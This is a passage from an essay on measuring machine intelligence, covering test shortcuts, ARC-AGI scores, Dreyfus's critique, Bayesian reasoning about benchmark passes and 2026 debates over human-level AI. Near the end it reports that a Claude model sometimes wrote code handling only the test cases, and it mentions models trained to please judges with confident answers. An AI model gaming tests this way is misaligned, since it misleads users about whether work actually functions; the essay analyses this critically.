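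*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compares small neural networks that draw the same picture, such as a skull, by calculating the colour of each point from its coordinates. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained others in the usual way to reproduce the finished pictures. The two kinds of network drew practically identical pictures but were organised differently inside. Changing a single connection in the Picbreeder skull network could open the skull's mouth or close one eye, and the picture still looked like a skull. Similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that made no sense.

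No test of the original picture could distinguish the two networks, but the first would be much easier to adapt to a new picture. Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models also contain much of this disorder, and that it makes them worse at learning new things, but they showed it only in small networks that draw pictures.

### New problems and ARC-AGI

A tester can give a system problems unlike any it has seen, instead of asking how it gets its answers. François Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, for this purpose in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles need only basic knowledge, such as what an object is and how to count to small numbers.

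Even this test had shortcuts. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that by 2020, a program could have reached 49% just by trying huge numbers of combinations of simple operations. In late 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5%, at a cost of nearly $5,000 per puzzle. Mitchell's group then tested o3 and two other models on simpler puzzles of the same type and also asked them to state the rule. When the models got the grid right, they gave the intended rule about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. Some of their other rules relied on the numbers that represented colours in the text version, such as 8 for light blue. When given pictures instead of text, the models sometimes stated the right rule but drew the wrong grid because they misjudged its size. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability on text and understated it on pictures.

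A second version, ARC-AGI-2, combined rules in more complicated ways. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that in May 2025 the released o3, which used much less computation than the early model, scored 53% on the first version and 3% on the second. An average person scored 60% on the second version, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The solver has to find out what its actions do, work out what counts as winning, and plan how to win. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that the static puzzles of the first two versions could not test exploration or the ability to discover a goal. Scores on the games depend on how many actions the solver takes compared with people, so trying everything until something works earns little. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people could solve all the games, while the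 best AI systems scored below 1% in March.

In "Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb" (November 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra from ARC Prize, which runs the test. The model scored 70.3% with the standard setup. With a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, it became the first model to reach 100%, in a run that ARC Prize verified. It also scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. In "Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka", also from November, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the standard setup.

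The setup connects the model to the game, so the extra 30 points came from changing the setup, not from a better model. The persona prompt in Jones and Bergen's experiment also raised a score without changing the model, but it supplied much of what the judges were looking for. An adapted setup could supply part of the solution, or it could just remove an obstacle, like the misjudged grid sizes in Mitchell's experiment. The 70.3% is the safer measure of what the model can do without special help, and it is already a large increase from under 1% eight months earlier.

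Developers may also have trained their models on similar games, as Sakaguchi's team trained RoBERTa on similar sentences. But that training would not explain how GPT-6.2 Astra can also control a simulated robot, or how the earlier GPT-6 Astra solved unpublished physics problems. The scores show that the leading models can now explore an unfamiliar game and find its goal, which models in March could almost never do.

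### Mitchell's proposals and human shortcuts

In an August 2026 interview for Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?*, Mitchell argued that researchers still lack good methods for measuring machine cognition. She thinks they should borrow some from psychologists who study babies and animals, who, like AI, can't be tested the way human adults are. She prefers more careful tests to harder ones, and her essay sets out six principles. Researchers should watch for their own tendency to see human qualities in machines, and design control experiments for every other explanation they can think of. They should vary the questions and try to find out how the system reaches its answers. They should ask whether a failure comes from a lack of ability or from some irrelevant difficulty. They should also study errors closely and publish negative results.

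Her example of good practice is a long dispute over whether babies prefer those who help others. In 2007, a study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, the babies preferred the puppet that had pushed it. The first group defended its result with new experiments, but in 2024 a study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. If the babies in the first study were responding to the bouncing, the researchers had mistaken a shortcut for moral judgement.

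Adults use shortcuts too. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, students had to say whether a conclusion followed logically from two statements. When it didn't follow, they still accepted it 71% of the time if it was believable, but only 10% of the time if it wasn't. They were often judging the conclusion instead of the argument, though the same students could reason well at other times. So finding that a model uses a shortcut doesn't prove that it lacks an ability that people have.

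A fair comparison has to give people the same altered questions. Mitchell and Martha Lewis gave people and GPT models letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" They then reordered the alphabet or replaced the letters with symbols. People did about as well as before, while the models did much worse. The models' success on the ordinary puzzles had evidently depended on the familiar alphabet in a way that people's had not.

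## Whether ease at one goal is evidence about the other

Tests like these measure what a system can do now, but people often take each rise in score as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked this habit in the 1960s, a time of small gains and ambitious predictions. Others make the opposite mistake and dismiss every success as just another trick.

### Dreyfus's tree

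In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern in game playing, problem solving and translation. An early success led to bold predictions, and then progress slowed or stopped. For example, Herbert Gelernter, who had written a program that proved school geometry theorems, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years. No machine had done so by 1965.

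The researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim tangible progress towards flight to the moon. The man is closer to the moon, by perhaps twenty metres out of 384,000 kilometres. But he can't get much further by climbing, and what he has learned about climbing trees won't help him build a rocket.

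Dreyfus thought AI's early successes were no guide to how it would do on other tasks, because they came from tasks where it was enough to work through the possibilities, which he called "counting out". He quoted a chess player who, while thinking aloud, noticed that a rook was undefended and only then began to work through possible moves. Programs could work through moves, but Dreyfus saw no evidence that the player had found the rook by counting through the whole board. He thought people noticed such things in some other way that no program had.

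Dreyfus also quoted Bar-Hillel, who had pointed out in 1960 that translation programs had solved many problems quickly because those were the simplest ones. A program that has solved 80% of the problems may therefore have done far less than 80% of the work. Dreyfus later wrote of the "first-step fallacy", a term he credited to Bar-Hillel, which is the mistake of assuming that the last step will succeed because the first one did.

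AI researchers were not persuaded. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, objected that failing to imagine an algorithm does not show that none exists. An early review in The New York Review of Books mentioned that the chess program MacHack had since beaten Dreyfus, and argued that old disappointments were becoming less relevant to the field's prospects.

Dreyfus's comparison of early AI to climbing a tree to reach the moon is convincing because we know how tall trees are and how far away the moon is. Nobody knew how far the early AI methods could go, or how far they needed to go. Deep Blue became chess champion largely by searching faster, but translation researchers had to start again with programs that learned from examples. Dreyfus showed that early success need not lead to the goal, but he could not show from the pattern of slowing progress alone that it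 wouldn't. As he acknowledged, progress can slow because a method has reached its limit or because the remaining problems are harder.

In a later essay, Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart described two schools of AI, one that took problem solving as its model of intelligence and relied on logic, and another that took learning as its model and relied on statistics. Hubert's original attack was aimed mainly at the first. By 1992, in *What Computers Still Can't Do*, he regarded that attack as a view of "a bygone period of history". Language models come from the second school, so their success is compatible with much of what he said about the first.

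### What follows from a cheap pass

Suppose that every machine with a certain ability would pass a certain test. The machines with the ability are then among the machines that pass, so the cheapest way to pass can't cost more than the cheapest way to get the ability:

cost of passing ≤ cost of the ability

If passing is hard by every possible method, building the ability is at least as hard, so if the ability is easy to build, passing is easy too. But if passing is easy, the ability could be just as easy to build or vastly harder. Easy imitation is therefore not evidence that the real ability is either near or far away. Nobody could have worked out the cost of growing a diamond from the price of cubic zirconia, for example.

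The claim that imitating intelligence is no harder than building it must use "hard" in the same sense for both, because a program can be short and still take decades to find. We also know only the methods people have found so far, and an easier one may exist. The claim assumes that an intelligent machine could also pass the test of imitation, which fails for Turing's game because such a machine could lose by being too unlike a person. Passing for human can then be harder than being intelligent, because the machine must be intelligent and also hide how it differs from a person.

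Whether a pass is evidence that *this particular machine* has the ability depends on how often machines without it would pass. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the machine has the ability are multiplied by

P(pass | ability) / P(pass | no ability)

where P stands for probability. Say we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a machine has the ability, and 90% of machines with the ability would pass. If 80% of machines without it would also pass, a pass raises our estimate only to 11%. If just 1% of them would, it rises to 91%. Finding a cheap trick makes the bottom number bigger, so it weakens the evidence from every pass in which the machine might have used the trick. That is why Colby and Hilf's random version of PARRY was so damaging to the original.

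### Two calendar programs with the same score

Suppose two programs give the day of the week for any date. Ledger looks up the answer in a table of the 10,958 days from 2000 to 2029, but 5% of the entries are wrong. For any other date, it picks a day of the week at random. Reckoner identifies leap years and calculates the answer from the fact that a date falls one day later in the week each year, or two days later if a 29 February comes in between. It gets 5% of its calculations wrong.

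| | Ledger | Reckoner |
|---|---|---|
| What it contains | 10,958 entries | a few lines of rules |
| Average score, 2000–2029 | 95% | 95% |
| Average score, 1900–1999 | 14% | 95% |
| Chance of ten correct answers out of ten, 1900–1999 | 1 in 282 million | 60% |

A tester could ask a thousand questions about dates in the 2000s, 2010s and 2020s and still not be able to tell from the scores which program was which. Ten questions about dates in the twentieth century would nearly always be enough to tell.

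Now suppose that both makers raise their scores on the original test from 95% to 99%. Ledger's maker hires a proofreader, which doesn't improve its answers for any other century. Reckoner's maker reduces its slips, which improves its answers for every century. The four-point gain is progress towards a general calendar program only in Reckoner's case, and we couldn't tell that from the scores alone.

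The example also shows why we can't infer that something is hard to build from the fact that it is easy to fake. Ledger is easy to make, but Reckoner takes up less space and probably took less typing. Someone who had seen only Ledger and concluded that real calendar calculation is very hard would have been wrong.

### When progress carries over

Progress at imitation is more likely to carry over to building intelligence when a test makes shortcuts fail. Open questioning prevents the makers from preparing for a short list of topics, as the Georgetown translators and the Loebner contestants did. A machine that has only memorised old problems fails on new ones. And if somebody can check the results, the machine gets no credit for merely sounding right. In terms of the inequality, each of these makes it harder to pass without the ability. If it becomes hard enough, the easiest way to pass is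 to have the ability, as Levesque argued for long sums.

Language model training met the condition about open questioning unusually well, because people write about nearly everything. Training on problems with checked answers then met the other two conditions. This explains why imitation led to progress toward intelligence in this case, when ELIZA's methods had not.

Progress at imitation doesn't carry over to intelligence when it comes from something intelligence doesn't need. The persona prompt made GPT-4.5 much better at passing for human without making it better at solving problems. The same can happen when developers train a model to please judges who can't tell a right answer from a confident one. It also happens when people outside the machine do the hard part. It is therefore useful to ask what produced the latest gain and whether more of it would produce the next one.

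Even under good conditions, a test supports conclusions only about the kinds of problem it covers. A machine that has proved a hundred new theorems will very likely prove more, but those theorems are much weaker evidence about whether it can choose a good research topic or run a company.

### The AI effect

In her history of the field, *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck described an "odd paradox" in which people stop regarding a solution as intelligence once AI researchers have found it, so the field is left with only its failures. The roboticist Rodney Brooks said in 2002 that as soon as people understand how a system works, they call it just computation. A joke attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler defines AI as whatever machines haven't done yet. People now call this tendency the AI effect.

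Some of this revision is reasonable. Before 1997, many people thought a machine would need broad intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did it without being able to do anything else, so by Bayes' rule they were right to stop counting chess as strong evidence of broad intelligence.

Revision becomes a bias when people drop a test without finding the trick that beat it. Someone who says that a horse is reading its questioner's face has to predict that the horse will fail when it can't see the face. But the charge that a language model is "merely imitating" may be unfalsifiable, because people can explain its failures as bad imitation and its successes as good imitation.

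Critics can avoid this by naming a task in advance. In the early 1960s Paul Armer, also of RAND, asked for a clearly defined task that was "incontestably 'thinking'" because only people could do it at the time, but that a machine might one day manage. Dreyfus answered that no digital computer would guess riddles, translate ordinary language in context or recognise varied and distorted patterns, but digital computers now do all three.

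Dreyfus wrote that progress on these tasks must wait for an entirely different kind of machine, with the brain as the only existing prototype. A defender could say that neural networks are loosely modelled on the brain, and that the digital computer only simulates them. This defence saves part of his view about methods. But he also made a testable claim, that the machines themselves could not be digital, and he was wrong about that.

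### The claim that AI already has human-level intelligence

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test experiment with Jones.) They argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence, which they defined, as is common, as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do.

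Johnson, who described the comment for the University of California, explains that it first sets aside several demands that people often make of machines. It argues that general intelligence doesn't have to be perfect, cover every subject, work as ours does or exceed ours, since no individual person meets all those demands. It then sorts the evidence into three tiers. The first is basic literacy and ordinary conversation. The second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. The comment concludes that the best models had reached the first two.

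They judge machines as we judge each other. We infer that other people understand from what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their view that no single test is definitive but "evidence accumulates".

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected in the replies to that article that we know more about other people than their behaviour. We also know that they have human brains and that nobody is feeding them answers. He compared this to shopping for apples, where a quick look is normally enough to recognise one, but not if the shopper knows that many people have been making convincing fakes. This is a good reason to start with a lower estimate for a machine than for a person. But enough evidence can overcome a low starting estimate, just as a shopper can check an apple by biting it. Maudlin thinks no amount of good output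 could do this, because a giant lookup table would produce the same output. He grants that such a table would be impossibly large, but cites language models as proof that an unintelligent system can produce good output without being that large. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. He would be moved by evidence about how a machine works or where it came from. For instance, he says he would more readily credit a silicon-based alien that had evolved.

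Chen and colleagues' claim can be tested. It would be weakened if models failed badly on problems unlike those in their training, or if their best results came from leaked answers. The results since February have mostly supported it, and some of the autumn's proofs arguably belong in the third tier. But their position can also be shielded from evidence. They say there is no sharp threshold for general intelligence, and they answer some failures by pointing out that people fail too. For example, they compare models' confident falsehoods to people's false memories. Two of the replies on Daily Nous point out that these errors are of different kinds, and that a professor can usually say which of her answers are uncertain. Another notes that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as biased towards humans. If a defender can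 excuse any failure in one of these ways, the claim that AI is intelligent becomes as unfalsifiable as the claim that it only imitates.

Others object to treating general intelligence as a single thing. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes the question more than the answer, on the grounds that human-level intelligence is a mix of different abilities and a machine may have some without the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, similarly expect AI to be superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, in combinations we never see in a person. That would help explain why the tree is a tempting picture. People who are good at hard mathematics can usually do simpler things too, so we expect the same of a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's view would lose support if the unevenness disappeared as models improved.

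### Critics who reject the claim on principle

In *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, Feser (2026) replied to Chen and colleagues that their definition of intelligence is too broad to separate it from mimicry. A miner who defines gold as a yellow metal can't use that definition to prove that he has found gold and not pyrite. Feser defines intelligence as the ability to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, this ability makes mathematics and language possible but does not consist of them.

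He goes further and says we already know that computers don't have it. He compares them to stage magicians, who use sleight of hand and so can't be doing real magic, however good the show is. He argues that a computer responds only to the physical properties of symbols, not to their meaning, so improving it can produce only a better simulation. He calls this a conceptual point about the machine's methods and denies that it is a rival to Chen and colleagues' explanation of the evidence.

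Several readers asked under the post what would count against this. One asked whether there is any behaviour that computers will never produce because it requires intelligence. The post gives no example. It says that programs often make mistakes about meaning, but that more data might fix this without changing anything important. So no performance could count against Feser's view. That is not a fault in a purely conceptual claim, but such a claim gives us no reason to expect machines to fail at anything.

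Feser's premises are still open to attack. Nerve cells also respond only to physical and chemical signals, so he needs a reason why brains are different. His reason, which he defends in his book *Immortal Souls*, is that the human intellect is not material. Someone who rejects that will find it hard to accept his argument about computers.

A shorter reply in the same journal, *AI and the human mind* (Vannacci, 2026), does say what evidence would be enough to establish that a machine is intelligent. Someone would have to show that the machine's known mechanism can't fully account for what it does. Vannacci argues that we know language models work by statistically predicting the next token, and that this explains their behaviour without any need for intelligence.

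No machine could meet this standard, because whatever a machine does, its mechanism does it. If neuroscientists completely explained the brain, people would fail too, unless we made an exception for them. Vannacci does make one, arguing that our concept of intelligence comes from people. But then knowing the mechanism isn't what disqualifies the machine. The argument also comes close to making a rule of what Brooks complained about, because it treats understanding how something works as a reason to deny that it is intelligent. And it overstates what we know, since we can know a model's training task without knowing how it found a particular proof.

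Emily Bender, a linguist who helped coin the phrase "stochastic parrot", rejects the terms of the debate. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, translate and match photographs of faces. She thinks grouping them creates the illusion of one thing that learns flexibly, when they are separate systems built for separate purposes. She also considers human intelligence ill-defined, so she offers no definition of the artificial kind.

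Her complaint about the word "intelligence" is fair, and nobody should treat success at predicting protein shapes as evidence about chatbots. But her claim that the systems are separate is a factual one, and it is weakened by the fact that one language model can now translate, write software, prove theorems and control a robot. Such results can't refute her claim that "intelligence" is too vague to be useful. People who agree with her can still ask whether a specific system can do a specific task, though, and most of the evidence about problem-solving can be restated in those terms.

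### Defining intelligence by process

Some researchers accept that output isn't enough and try to say what else to measure. In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) hold that intelligence is the activity of trying, failing and revising, and that a finished proof or painting is only a trace of it. They call two systems weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their processes share seven features: the solver makes many attempts, returns to the work over time, copes with uncertainty, responds to resistance from its material, judges which problems are worth solving, answers to others and is changed by the work.

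They say that today's AI agents actually have some of these features but only appear to have others, and that none of them frames the problem it is solving. They propose audits that would score people and machines on the same tasks. Evidence could overturn their claim, because a machine might pass the audits.

It is less clear what an audit would measure. Richardson and colleagues find the same cycle of trial and revision in honeybee swarms and slime moulds, which solve very few kinds of problem. A person who sees the answer at once goes through less of this process than one who struggles for a week, but we don't usually call her less intelligent. The seven features look more like a good description of how people do difficult creative work than a definition of the ability to solve new problems. An audit could still help predict which systems will cope when nobody has set the problem for them.

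Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025), in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)*, look at how a system is organised. They list five components that they think true intelligence needs, including senses that feed a shared representation of the world, built-in directives, and knowledge that the system can reorganise without retraining, and they give criteria for each that a system could fail. They define mimicry as producing the visible signs of a capacity without the mechanism that the capacity is "ordinarily taken to require". They add that a mimic might be more useful than the real thing.

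This lets people check a charge of mimicry by looking inside the machine. But the result depends a lot on how they read "ordinarily taken to require". Someone who thinks addition requires carrying would have to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku only mimics addition, though by Levesque's standard the model really adds.

Subasioglu and Subasioglu argue against Chen and colleagues that a series of tests is only as good as the tests in it, and that a high score can reflect what a system has already seen as well as what it can work out. Both points are sound. They also cite the very low scores of earlier models on ARC-AGI-2, but GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored far higher. Anyone who took the low scores as evidence against general intelligence should count Astra's score as some evidence for it. Subasioglu and Subasioglu could instead rely on their five components, since a test score can't show whether a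 system has them. But they leave open whether even a system with all five would be truly intelligent.

### Proofs and programs that work

The word "simulation" suggests a gap between the model and the real thing, but only some simulations have one. Denis (2026), in *Conversing with a Conversational Agent*, points out that a simulated storm produces no rain and that a flight simulator takes nobody anywhere. But a computer that multiplies two numbers has really multiplied them, and a chess program really plays chess. Denis argues that a machine that simulates conversation likewise really converses, without claiming that it is conscious or that what it says is reliable.

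If every step of a proof follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, whether the proof came from a mathematician, a language model or random typing. A valid proof from a language model is therefore a real proof, not an imitation of one. Feser's comparison with stage magic fails here, because an audience that could inspect everything at a magic show would find the trick, while inspecting a valid proof reveals no trick.

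A working program is a more complicated case. People usually say a program works when it has passed some tests, but a program can pass those by storing the answers. Given a hundred test dates, a coding model could write either Ledger or Reckoner and get the same mark. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote code that handled only the test cases. The user therefore needs to run more tests or read the code to find out whether the program has the ability or only imitates it.

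Whether a machine is "really" intelligent matters in practice only for work that nobody has fully checked, because the user then has to decide how far to trust the machine on a problem unlike the earlier ones. Someone hiring an accountant faces the same decision, and looks for evidence that the accountant has a method as well as a record of correct answers.
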